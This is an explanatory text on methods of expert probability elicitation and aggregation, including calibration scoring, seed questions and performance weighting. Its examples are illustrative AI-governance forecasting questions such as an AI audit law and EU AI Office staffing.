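The simplest method is to ask the expert directly for a probability from 0 to 100 per cent. Experts who find this hard can compare bets instead. The analyst offers a choice between $100 if the audit law passes by the deadline and $100 if someone draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 20 of them red. If the expert prefers to bet on the law, the analyst replaces other balls with red ones until the expert no longer cares which bet to take. If that happens at 30 red balls, the expert's probability is 30 per cent. A probability wheel works the same way, but the analyst widens or narrows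 a coloured sector on a spinning disc.

Both bets should pay on the same day, because otherwise the expert may simply prefer the one that pays sooner. An expert who would lose work if the law failed might also value the $100 more in that case, and so choose a bet for reasons unrelated to its probability. The first bag can also anchor the expert's answer, so it makes sense to approach the answer once from a low number and once from a high one.

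Some analysts also ask for a lowest and a highest probability, such as 20 and 40 per cent. Hanea and colleagues point out that these bounds have no clear meaning for an event that happens only once. They would still ask for them, because the bounds may prompt the expert to think about how they might be wrong. But they would use only the best estimate in the analysis. They call the supposed benefit of asking for bounds sensible but insufficiently tested.

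### Asking for a range

For quantities, bounds have a clear meaning. An analyst might ask how many staff the safety unit of the EU's AI Office will have on 31 December 2027. In the format that analysts usually use with the Classical Model, the expert gives three percentiles, for example 35 for the 5th, 80 for the 50th and 180 for the 95th. The expert is then giving a 90 per cent probability that the true number is between 35 and 180.

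SHELF instead lets the expert divide the range into equally likely parts. The expert starts with limits, say 20 and 250, and would be very surprised if the true number fell outside them. The analyst challenges these limits, for example by asking whether the expert would assume a mistake in a report that the unit had 260 staff. If not, the upper limit is too low. The expert then picks a median, say 80, so that the number is as likely to be above it as below. Splitting each half the same way gives the quartiles, perhaps 60 and 110. The expert should be equally happy to bet on fewer than 60 staff, 60 to 80, 80 to 110, or more than 110.

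The four-step format asks for the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the interval contains the true value. Suppose an expert gives a range of 50 to 140, a best guess of 80, and 60 per cent confidence. To compare experts who state different levels of confidence, analysts stretch or shrink the intervals to a common level, often 80 per cent. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, did this by multiplying each bound's distance from the best guess by the ratio of the two levels. Here the ratio is 80/60, so the interval becomes 40 to 160. This is only an approximation, because for a normal distribution, an interval stretched this way from 60 per cent would contain the true value about 74 per cent of the time, not 80.

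### Experiments on ranges

Overconfidence is a problem for all these formats. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90 per cent intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about the IT industry and about the university, so that each group was expert on one subject. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the true value, but they must also have been narrower, or they would have contained it more often.

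O'Hagan partly defends the people in such studies, since researchers may pick questions because the answers are surprising, and then even sensible intervals will often miss the true value. But experts may also give narrow ranges to look knowledgeable.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested whether the four-step format helps by comparing it with a three-step format, which sets the confidence level in advance and asks for the two limits and a best guess. Two groups of epidemiologists and public health experts (21 and 24 people) predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, 80 per cent intervals contained the true value 68.1 per cent of the time, which is still overconfident but less so than in earlier research.

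The second and third studies favoured the four-step format by 0.61 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. With so few experts, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the advantage could be negligible or very large. The experts were also predicting quantities that scientists measure regularly, and questions about AI governance rarely involve such quantities.

In the four-step format, the expert gives the limits before the best guess, so that the guess doesn't become an anchor. Mandel and colleagues tested this order on 550 members of the public in three experiments. Each person answered 18 questions, and 12 of them were about what other participants did or knew, so nobody could look up those answers.

 

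The order of the questions made no significant difference to calibration. Intervals adjusted to 80 per cent confidence contained the true value 65, 67 and 62 per cent of the time in the three experiments. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last, by about 0.29 standard deviations overall. The experiments didn't test whether letting people state their own confidence helps.

Some studies suggest that the way an interval is elicited affects overconfidence. Mandel and colleagues cite a study by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people were less overconfident when they assigned a confidence level to an interval than when they produced an interval for a given level. Soll and Klayman found less overconfidence when people gave the lower and upper bounds in separate questions than when they gave the whole interval at once. In a study by Budescu and Du, 90 per cent intervals were too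 narrow, 70 per cent intervals about right and 50 per cent intervals too wide. This supports O'Hagan's preference for quartiles over extreme quantiles, although an expert's quartiles may be a little too far apart.

An expert can also spread probability over a set of ready-made intervals that cover every possible value. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, found that this worked better than asking for a 90 per cent interval, and that people who had done it considered a wider range of values when they later gave ordinary intervals. Part of the benefit may come from another bias, since people tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories they see. When O'Hagan asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics, they gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7 per cent as one category,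 and 10.4 per cent in total when he split it in two. The sample was small, but an analyst who uses categories should avoid dividing one outcome more finely than the others.

### Very small probabilities

Suppose the analyst asks whether the FRONTIER Act itself will become law before the current Congress ends in early January. The expert says 1 per cent, but may mean only "almost certainly not" and could as easily have said 0.1 per cent. The event is ten times as likely at 1 per cent as at 0.1 per cent, which matters to someone preparing for it.

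People seem to judge a probability such as 95 per cent no more finely than the words "almost sure". O'Hagan asked a small group to imagine a taxi ride to Heathrow Airport that usually takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95 per cent confident the ride would not exceed, and others a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. The average answer was about 90 minutes in both groups.

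Scores hardly help to check very small probabilities. If the true probability is 0.1 per cent, an expert who says 1 per cent adds only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 to the expected Brier score. Past cases don't help much either unless there are a great many of them. Even if none of 300 comparable bills had become law, the true rate could still be 1 per cent, because at that rate 300 failures in a row would occur about one time in twenty.

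Odds and frequencies make the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance easier to see. The first is 99 to 1 against, or 1 in 100, and the second is 999 to 1 against, or 1 in 1,000. Wintle and colleagues report that people understand frequencies more easily than probabilities and make fewer mistakes, such as neglecting base rates, when using them. However, a new format won't give an expert the knowledge to tell whether an event has a 1% or a 0.1% chance. Frequencies help most when there are real cases to count.

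Experts often find it easier to break the event into steps. The expert might give the House a 5 per cent chance of passing the bill in time, the Senate a 20 per cent chance of following if the House does, and the president a 90 per cent chance of signing it in time if both do. Multiplying these gives 0.9 per cent, and the expert never had to judge anything smaller than 5 per cent. But errors multiply too, so doubling the first two numbers raises the result to 3.6 per cent. The expert also has to remember other routes, such as attaching the bill to a larger one that Congress is about to pass.

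Answers of 0 and 100 per cent are especially suspect. Mellers and colleagues found that when Good Judgment Project forecasters claimed certainty early in a question's forecasting period, they were right only about 70 per cent of the time.

### Checks, written reasons and a later review

The analyst can check the expert's numbers against each other. For example, a median of 80 staff and an upper quartile of 110 imply that the chance of at least 100 staff is between 25 and 50 per cent. If the expert also gave that event 60 per cent, one of the answers has to change. The analyst should show the expert the conflict and ask which number feels wrong. This often reveals that the expert understood one question differently from how the analyst meant it.

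Such conflicts are common, at least among the public. In Mandel and colleagues' first two experiments, only about 75 per cent of the sets of answers were complete and correctly ordered, with the best guess between the limits. The share rose to 89 per cent in the third experiment, where the researchers put the task first and reminded participants of the order.

An analyst can also correct inconsistent probabilities by calculation. If the expert gives the audit law a 30 per cent chance of passing and an 80 per cent chance of not passing, the total is 10 points too high. The analyst can take 5 points off each to get 25 and 75 per cent. Mandel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adjusting four related probabilities to fit the rules of probability improved accuracy by 0.96 standard deviations, much more than any improvement they got from changing the order of questions.

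The expert then writes down the base rate, the facts that moved the estimate up or down, and what news would change it. SHELF has forms for this, so readers can see how the expert reached the number and decide how much to rely on it. The record also protects against hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew it would happen.

A review some months later catches estimates that the expert has failed to update. Mellers and colleagues say those early "certain" forecasts failed because forecasters didn't update them. The tournament's top performers, whom the project grouped into elite teams, averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.4 for ordinary forecasters working alone. For the audit law, the expert should at least review the estimate when the new Congress begins, when a committee votes and when a sponsor drops out. The record should keep each old estimate beside the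 new one, because analysts may want to score both.

### What training achieves

The Good Judgment Project provides the best test of training on political questions, because it assigned volunteers to training at random and scored them on real events. In the first year, some volunteers took a course in probability that covered base rates, averaging several estimates and common biases. Others learned to build scenarios and question assumptions. Each course took about 45 minutes. Later courses combined the two and took at most an hour.

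Chang and colleagues report four years of results. The project's Brier score sums the squared errors for both outcomes, so on yes-or-no questions it is twice the score used earlier, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.5.

| Tournament | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% (probability), 11% (scenarios) |
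| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These gains are modest, but they took less than an hour to achieve. Taking part in an earlier year did not by itself significantly improve accuracy, which fits Rae and Alexander's doubts about experience. The volunteers were well educated, but most were not specialists in the questions they answered, so an AI policy expert might gain more or less than they did.

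The results for people who worked alone are the most relevant to a single expert. Mellers and colleagues found that in the first year, probability training lowered these forecasters' scores (lower is better) from 0.44 to 0.40 in the first week of a question and from 0.31 to 0.29 in the last. Untrained forecasters did much better in the last week than trained ones did in the first, because more was known by then. The audit question still has more than a year to run, so an expert who answers it now is forecasting at the stage when training helped more.

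## How do seed questions score an expert?

Even after a careful interview, an expert may give ranges that are too narrow or probabilities that are too extreme. Analysts who use the Classical Model test for this with seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. They use the expert's responses to compute a calibration score, which measures how well the stated probabilities fit the correct answers, and an information score, which measures how concentrated those probabilities are.

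### The calibration score

For each seed, the expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which divide the possible values into four bins. With the earlier answers of 35, 80 and 180 staff, the bins are up to 35, 35 to 80, 80 to 180, and above 180. The expert's probabilities for these bins are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. These probabilities are the same for every seed, even if some seeds are about fines or audit reports, so the analyst can pool the results from all the seeds.

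The analyst counts how many true answers fall into each bin and divides by the number of seeds, M. This gives four observed shares, s. The gap between these and the stated probabilities, p, is their relative information:

I(s, p) = Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

The sum is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing to it. The analyst then multiplies the sum by 2M, because the same gap is stronger evidence when it comes from more seeds.

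If the expert's percentiles are right and the seeds are independent, then with many seeds 2M × I follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (three, because the four shares must add up to 1). The calibration score is the probability of getting a value from this distribution at least as large as the one the analyst found. This is the chance that an expert with the right percentiles would do at least this badly.

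Take an expert who answers ten seeds. One true answer falls below the 5th percentile, four fall in each of the middle bins, and one falls above the 95th percentile:

2 × 10 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)] = 0.89

The chance of a value at least this large is 0.83. If the shares are instead 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, the same calculation gives a value of 10.62 and a score of about 0.014.

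| True answers in the four bins | 2M × I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 5, 4, 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2 | 10.62 | 0.014 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

The score falls quickly after two misses. An expert who misses five answers in ten scores 0.014, and McKenzie and colleagues found that 90 per cent intervals typically miss about that often. Such intervals should miss only one answer in ten, but in the table the expert with two misses scores higher than the expert with one, because one of the two answers is above its interval and the other is below.

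### Why small differences mean little

An expert can score at most 0.83 on ten seeds, because a perfect score would require half a true answer to fall into a bin. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that a score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds. They also describe two invented experts who give identical ranges for ten seeds and differ only in four medians. The first expert gets those four medians exactly right and scores 0.39, while the second scores 0.83. An answer equal to the median counts towards the bin below it, so the first expert has six answers in the second bin and two in the third. Hanea and Nane conclude that both experts are well calibrated and that the difference of 0.44 should not count against either. They treat scores above a threshold, often 0.05, as good and advise against finer comparisons.

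The chi-square distribution is also a poor approximation with so few seeds. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five expected observations in every bin, though analysts often relax this to one. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) notes that ten seeds give an expected half an observation in each outer bin. No result with ten seeds fits the stated probabilities better than 1, 4, 4, 1, so the exact chance of doing at least that badly is 1, but the approximation gives 0.83.

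The approximation therefore gives scores that are too low at the top of the scale and too high at the bottom. In simulations reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), only 2.9 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 with ten independent seeds, when 5 per cent should have. With thirty seeds, 5.2 per cent did.

Scores also depend on the number of seeds. An expert whose shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 scores 0.83 with ten seeds but 0.03 with a hundred, because a hundred answers are enough to show that the ranges are slightly too narrow. To compare experts who answered different numbers of seeds, the analyst keeps each expert's shares but calculates every score using the smallest number of seeds any of them answered.

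How many seeds does it take to expose a badly calibrated expert? Calleo simulated overconfident experts with thirty independent seeds and counted how often they scored below 0.05:

| Width of the expert's ranges, compared with the right width | How often a 90 per cent range contains the truth | Experts scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 23% |
| 65% | 72% | 65% |
| 50% | 59% | 96% |

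With thirty seeds, the score therefore detects severe overconfidence almost every time but misses most mild cases. It also detected only 54 per cent of experts whose medians were all too high or all too low by half a standard deviation. Cooke says that ten seeds can identify only large differences between experts, but defends using ten because panels usually contain such differences. He also says the score is meant to measure how well the data support an expert's probabilities, not to reject experts.

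The standard score ignores where in a bin the true answer falls, so 81 staff and 179 staff count the same if the bin runs from 80 to 180. Nane and Cooke (2023), in *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores*, developed a score that uses the position within the bin and has an exact distribution even for a few seeds. But it ignores the direction of errors, so an expert whose medians are always too low can score as well as one whose errors go both ways. The standard score penalizes one-sided errors. For example, it is 0.003 when nine true answers fall in the third bin and one in the fourth. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, compared five such measures on 49 studies and also found that the newer score misses important biases. An expert who always underestimates what regulators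 will do has this kind of bias, so the standard score is the safer choice for governance questions.

### Seeds that share a surprise

The calibration score assumes that the seeds are independent. Suppose ten seeds are about how many AI laws each of ten US states will pass in 2027, and that spring Congress bars states from regulating AI. All ten numbers might then fall below the expert's 5th percentiles. The score would count ten misses, although they all resulted from one event that the expert didn't foresee.

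Calleo estimated how much this matters in three real studies. The seeds in each study covered similar quantities in several regions and periods. The 21 seeds on political violence carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, the 18 on terrorism and conflict about as much as 13, and the 20 on oil and economic growth about as much as 11. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how the seeds are related. For political violence, they ranged from about 8 to 15.

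A simple correction replaces M in the formula with the effective number of seeds. An expert with 20 seeds and shares of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.006. If those seeds are equivalent to only 11 independent ones, the score rises to 0.08. Without a correction, the analyst may give good experts low scores. In one of Calleo's simulations with thirty related seeds, 26 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05.

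No formula fully solves the problem, because a single set of outcomes can't show whether the expert is biased or one surprise affected all the answers. If every regulator in the set turns out to be larger than the expert's median estimate, the expert may habitually underestimate the size of regulators, or one unforeseen budget increase may have enlarged them all. It helps to choose seed questions whose answers depend on different causes, even if some are then less similar to the target question.

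### The information score and the combined score

An expert could earn a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless. The information score therefore rewards concentrated distributions. It compares each one with a flat distribution over the same set of values, called the intrinsic range. To find this range, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and, for a seed, the true answer. The analyst then extends it at each end, usually by 10 per cent of its width. Some quantities have obvious limits, such as 0 and 100 for a percentage.

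The analyst treats all values within a bin as equally likely. If r_k is the fraction of the intrinsic range that bin k covers, the information score for one question is

Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k)

and the expert's overall score is the average over all questions. It is zero for a flat distribution. The expert who put the share of developers with a safety framework at 60, 85 and 98 per cent cut the range from 0 to 100 into bins that cover 0.60, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.02 of it. That answer scores 0.74.

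Narrower ranges usually score higher. In Hanea and Nane's examples, also on a range from 0 to 100, an expert who gives percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores about twice as much. But an expert who gives 15, 17 and 75 scores as much as the one who gives 40, 50 and 60, despite spanning 60 points, because 45 per cent of the probability is between 15 and 17.

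The combined score is the product of the two:

combined score = calibration score × information score

An expert's combined score is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off that the analyst chooses. With this cut-off, experts do best in the long run by stating what they believe. According to Cooke, information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so the combined score depends mostly on calibration. An expert with a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55 gets 0.46, while an expert with scores of 0.014 and 1.15 gets 0.016. In a panel, the combined scores determine each expert's weight.

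The calibration score works unchanged for a single expert because it uses only that person's answers, but the information score needs adjusting. Without a panel, the expert's own percentiles set the intrinsic range for a target question, so any answer that is symmetric around its median scores 0.02, however narrow it is. The problem is worse on seed questions, where the range also stretches to include the true answer, so an expert who is badly wrong gets a higher information score. For example, if a lone expert gives percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 staff, the score is 0.02 when the truth is 52 and 1.8 when it is 200. An analyst with one expert should therefore fix the range for each question in advance.

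### Choosing the seeds

The whole method rests on the assumption that experts who do well on the seeds will also do well on the target questions. This is more plausible if the two are alike. Hanea and Nane distinguish seeds by whether they come from the same field as the target or an adjacent one, and by whether they ask for a prediction or a retrodiction, meaning an answer that already exists but that the expert doesn't know. For a target question on the future staff of the EU AI Office's safety unit, the four types might be:

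| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Same field | The unit's staff in a report due next month (most desirable) | The unit's staff two years ago, from an unpublished report (reasonably desirable) |
| Adjacent field | A data protection authority's staff in a report due next month (reasonably desirable) | That authority's staff two years ago (last resort) |

Analysts seldom have enough predictions that will resolve soon, so most seeds in practice are of the two "reasonably desirable" types. Retrodictions need more supervision, because an expert could look up the answers. In remote studies, Hanea and Nane want a facilitator to go through the retrodictions with the expert on a video call, unless all the seeds are predictions. They also warn against seeds that only test memory. A good seed makes the expert weigh several sources of uncertainty, as the target question does.

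The original advice was to use eight to ten seed questions, however many target questions there are. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 if there are no more than 35 target questions and the experts have at least a day. They say this comes from experience, not from studies of how experts behave or tire. In the 49 studies that Nane and Cooke analysed, experts answered between 7 and 21 seed questions, and 21 studies used exactly ten.

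Some critics want far more seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. No expert will answer that many questions for one study. But the estimate is for small differences, and a much smaller set can still reveal an expert whose ranges miss the true value half the time.

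Seeds should also take the same form as the target questions. Hanea and Nane see no reason to believe that skill at one kind of judgement carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who gave better percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities. If the target is the probability that Congress passes an audit law, the seeds should also be yes-or-no events, because good percentiles for staff numbers are weak evidence of skill at judging that probability.

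### Scoring yes-or-no events

Most governance questions are about events, but the standard Classical Model and Excalibur, the free software analysts use with it, cover only continuous quantities. Cooke proposed a version for events in 1991. In *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, Hanea and Nane (2019) know of only a couple of real applications of this version, and think one reason is the number of seed questions it needs.

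The need for more seeds is easy to see. Suppose an expert gives each of ten independent events an 80 per cent chance, and only six happen. This looks like overconfidence, but a perfectly calibrated expert would see six or fewer happen about 12 per cent of the time:

P(X ≤ 6) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(10−k), for k from 0 to 6, = 0.121

If thirty of fifty happen, the share is the same, but a calibrated expert would do that badly only about one time in a thousand.

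Suppose the expert is overconfident, and events given an 80 per cent probability happen only 60 per cent of the time. The analyst decides to call the expert overconfident only if a calibrated expert would do at least as badly less than 5 per cent of the time. With ten events, five or fewer must happen to meet this standard, and the analyst has a 37 per cent chance of detecting the overconfidence. With fifty events, 34 or fewer must happen, and the chance rises to 90 per cent. But if the true rate is 70 per cent, the analyst has only a 43 per cent chance of detecting the overconfidence, even with fifty events.

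These fifty events must all be ones to which the expert gives 80 per cent. Every quantity seed tests the same four probabilities, but an expert who forecasts events will say 10 per cent for one and 65 for the next. In Cooke's version, the expert therefore sorts the events into ten bins, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If n_i events go into bin i and a share s_i of them happen, the test statistic is

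Σ 2n_i [s_i ln(s_i / p_i) + (1 − s_i) ln((1 − s_i) / (1 − p_i))]

The analyst compares this statistic with a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom, one for each bin. A rule of thumb for using the chi-square approximation requires n_i × p_i and n_i × (1 − p_i) to be at least 4. The lowest bin needs 80 events (80 × 0.05 = 4), and the bin for 0.45 needs nine. An expert who uses all ten bins would have to forecast at least 288 events.

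The Brier score needs no bins, and an analyst can calculate it for any number of events, but luck affects it just as much. If an expert gives each of ten events a probability of 80 per cent and six happen, the Brier score is 0.28, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent. A perfectly calibrated expert would score that badly or worse in the same 12 per cent of cases.

Cooke makes a different objection, that the Brier score can favour a badly calibrated forecaster, as when Lena beat Ruth. Nane and Cooke illustrate it with two people who each forecast rain on 1,000 days and put 100 days into each of the ten bins. For the first, it rains on 5 per cent of the "5 per cent" days, 15 per cent of the "15 per cent" days, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days given a probability below 50 per cent and always rains on days given a higher one. Converted to Brier scores, where lower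 is better, their results are 0.17 for the first forecaster, who is perfectly calibrated, and 0.08 for the second.

Cooke thinks relying on the second forecaster would be dangerous. It would be for someone who takes the numbers at face value and, for instance, insures against a flood because of a "45 per cent" chance of rain. But someone who knew the forecaster's record could treat every number above 50 per cent as certain rain and never be wrong. An analyst with enough seeds should therefore look at both scores, because good discrimination is valuable even if the probabilities need adjusting.

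Hanea and Nane tried to reduce the number of seed questions needed by using a calibration score that has an exact distribution. The score counts the events that happened across all the bins and compares the total with the number the expert's probabilities imply. This works with any number of events, but errors in different bins can cancel out. Suppose an expert gives ten events a 25 per cent chance and another ten a 75 per cent chance, then all of the first ten happen and none of the second ten do. The total is ten, exactly as expected, so the expert gets a perfect score of 1 despite very poor forecasts.

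Hanea and Nane tested the new score on 84 people who had each forecast at least ten geopolitical events between 2011 and 2015, in the same US intelligence tournament as the Good Judgment Project. They compared it with Cooke's score, calculated once with the chi-square distribution and once with a simulated one. For one person with ten forecasts, Cooke's score was 0.20 with chi-square and 0.44 with the simulation, while the new score was 0.86. For another, with 75 forecasts, the three results were 0.55, 0.77 and 0.18. They consider the new score promising but unstable, and say it needs more work. For now, the result for a single expert with 20 or 30 events may depend as much on the choice of score as on the forecasts.

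An analyst can avoid some of these problems by asking for dates, as LEAP did. The standard calibration score then applies, provided that the target question also asks for a date. But the analyst can't place an event in a bin until it happens or the expert's 95th percentile has passed. Scoring only the events that have already happened would over-represent early ones and make the expert's dates look too late. And an expert who thinks a bill has a 30 per cent chance of ever passing can't give a median date.

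## Does weighting experts by their scores beat a simple average?

The simplest way to combine several experts' answers to the same question is to average them, which gives every expert the same weight. The Classical Model instead gives more weight to experts who scored well on the seed questions. For quantities such as staff numbers, the evidence favours this performance weighting, mainly because it produces narrower ranges. There is much less evidence for events such as the passage of an audit law.

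### How scores become weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the combined score, which is the calibration score times the information score, or zero below the cut-off:

weight = combined score ÷ sum of all the experts' combined scores

Suppose Maya, Carl and Ines each give 90 per cent ranges for ten seed questions about the size of regulators. The true answer falls outside Maya's range on two questions, Carl's on four and Ines's on five.

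| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight without a cut-off | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.457 | 83% | 85% |
| Carl | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 14% | 15% |
| Ines | 0.014 | 1.15 | 0.016 | 3% | 0% |

Ines gives the narrowest ranges, but they miss so often that she has little influence even without a cut-off.

The analyst then asks how many staff the safety unit of the EU's AI Office will have at the end of 2027. Maya's distribution implies a 30 per cent chance of at least 100 staff, Carl's 50 per cent and Ines's 90 per cent. A simple average gives 57 per cent. Performance weighting with the cut-off gives 0.85 × 30 + 0.15 × 50 = 33 per cent.

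Analysts often choose the cut-off by trying each possible value, scoring the resulting combination on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeping the value that does best. A cut-off just above 0.10 would leave only Maya. It is common for only one expert to remain. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 studies, and in 12 of them the weighted combination was identical to the best expert's answers.

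The weights in the table are global, so they stay the same for every question. Item-specific weights instead multiply each expert's calibration score by their information score on the question at hand. If Maya gave an unusually wide range for the safety unit, with an information score of 0.30, and Carl gave an unusually narrow one, with a score of 2.40, the products would be 0.25 and 0.24, and the two experts would count almost equally. Experts can thus reduce their influence on questions where they feel unsure by giving wider ranges. According to Colson and Cooke, most analysts use item-specific weights.

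### Averaging ranges and pooling distributions

Suppose one expert gives a 90 per cent range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging their percentiles produces a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range but covers only values that both consider very unlikely.

Pooling avoids this by averaging the probabilities that the experts give to each value. The pooled distribution has half its probability around 0 to 1 and half around 10 to 11, so its 90 per cent range runs from just above 0 to just below 11, which reflects how much the experts disagree. The average can weight experts equally or by their performance.

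*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2016, inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for Salmonella, and 48 experts estimated how many were positive. The true number was 200, but the average of the experts' medians was 533. The magazine *Resources* reports that pooling the estimates with equal weights gave a median of 286 and a 90 per cent range of 1 to 4,769, while pooling them with performance weights gave a median of 230 and a range of 60 to 350.

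Cooke and colleagues chose that example to illustrate the method, but the pattern holds across 570 predictions. Averaging medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as pooling with equal weights did, and 1.65 times as large as pooling with performance weights did. Errors with equal weights were therefore only about 1.13 times as large as errors with performance weights. Most of the gain came from asking for ranges and pooling them properly, which requires no seed questions.

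Averaging percentiles also makes the combined ranges overconfident. Colson and Cooke report that the averaged percentiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies, while the best single expert scored that badly in only seven.

Pooling has a drawback too, because the pooled distribution can have several peaks when experts disagree. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* questions whether such a distribution makes sense. In its study of a new test for motor neurone disease, the equally weighted distribution implied that the test was likely to detect about 80 per cent of certain cases, or nearly all of them, but unlikely to detect 90 per cent, although there was no medical reason for such a gap.

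### Combining probabilities for an event

For a yes-or-no event, each expert gives only one probability. If three experts put the chance of a federal audit law at 1, 30 and 50 per cent, the simple average is 27 per cent.

An analyst can instead average the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The three experts' log-odds are −4.60, −0.85 and 0, and their average of −1.81 corresponds to a probability of 14 per cent. This method gives extreme answers more influence. If the first expert had said 0.1 per cent, the simple average would hardly change, but the log-odds average would fall to 7 per cent. The extra influence is sensible if the expert knows the bill cannot pass, but harmful if the expert just means "almost certainly not". An answer of zero would force the average to zero, so analysts first replace it with a small positive number.

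Weighted and simple averages can both be too cautious. Suppose two experts start from a base rate of 10 per cent for a law passing and each reach 25 per cent, one because a leading company backs the law and the other because of an unrelated private conversation with a committee chair. Each piece of evidence triples the odds, so someone who knew both would raise them from 1:9 to 9:9, or 50 per cent. Either average of the two forecasts is still 25 per cent, which would be right if both experts had relied on the same evidence.

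Analysts therefore sometimes extremise the average, which usually means moving it away from 50 per cent and towards 0 or 100. In the example, this would lower the 25 per cent, although the evidence supports raising it. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues mention a proposal to move the average away from the base rate instead, but say that analysts usually don't know the base rate. Analysts can at least estimate one for bills in Congress.

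Hanea and colleagues compared these methods on three sets of forecasts. One covered whether 25 published research findings would replicate. The other two covered 155 and 304 events from the US intelligence tournament in which the Good Judgment Project took part. For the research findings, their extremising formula turned an average of 60 per cent into 77 per cent, and 70 per cent into 94 per cent. In each set, extremising did best on at least three of the four performance measures, and the simple average did worst on at least two.

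These results are weaker than they look because Hanea and colleagues tuned the formula to the same outcomes on which they tested it, and within each set the methods' Brier scores differed by at most 0.04. The simple average was also on the right side of 50 per cent in more than 84 per cent of cases. Extremising makes errors worse if experts are often on the wrong side, so an analyst should first check how often a panel's past averages were on the right side.

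### How much the experts talk to each other

The experts' answers also depend on what they hear from each other beforehand. In a Delphi study, they see each other's answers between questionnaires. They often remain anonymous and need not meet, so a senior colleague has less chance to dominate.

In SHELF, experts make private judgements, then discuss their differences and agree on one distribution. Because full agreement may be impossible, the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

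The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") falls between these two. Experts research the question, give a private estimate, and then see and discuss everyone's estimates and reasons. Each then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates with a formula. The experts don't have to agree, and the formula still includes unusual estimates.

The Classical Model can be used after any procedure that ends with each expert answering individually. Cooke and colleagues describe both separate interviews and meetings where experts talk before answering individually. They think meetings save time but make each expert less engaged.

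*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* tested SHELF, performance weighting and equal weighting with the same three neurology specialists and ten seed questions. SHELF had the best results on two of three scores, and the two weighting methods did about equally well on both. Performance weighting came first on the third score, which measures only how close the medians were to the truth. But with three people and ten questions, one unusual answer can change the ranking. SHELF's distributions also tended to be the narrowest, perhaps because discussion made the specialists either better informed or overconfident.

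In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues added performance weights to the IDEA protocol. They used answers from 58 experts, in eight groups, to 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The median calibration score was 0.36 both with equal weights and with most kinds of performance weights. The median information score rose from 1.14 with equal weights to between 1.56 and 1.68 with all the performance weights except unoptimised global ones. However, they tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, which favours weighting. They call the improvement modest and say it is not guaranteed in other cases.

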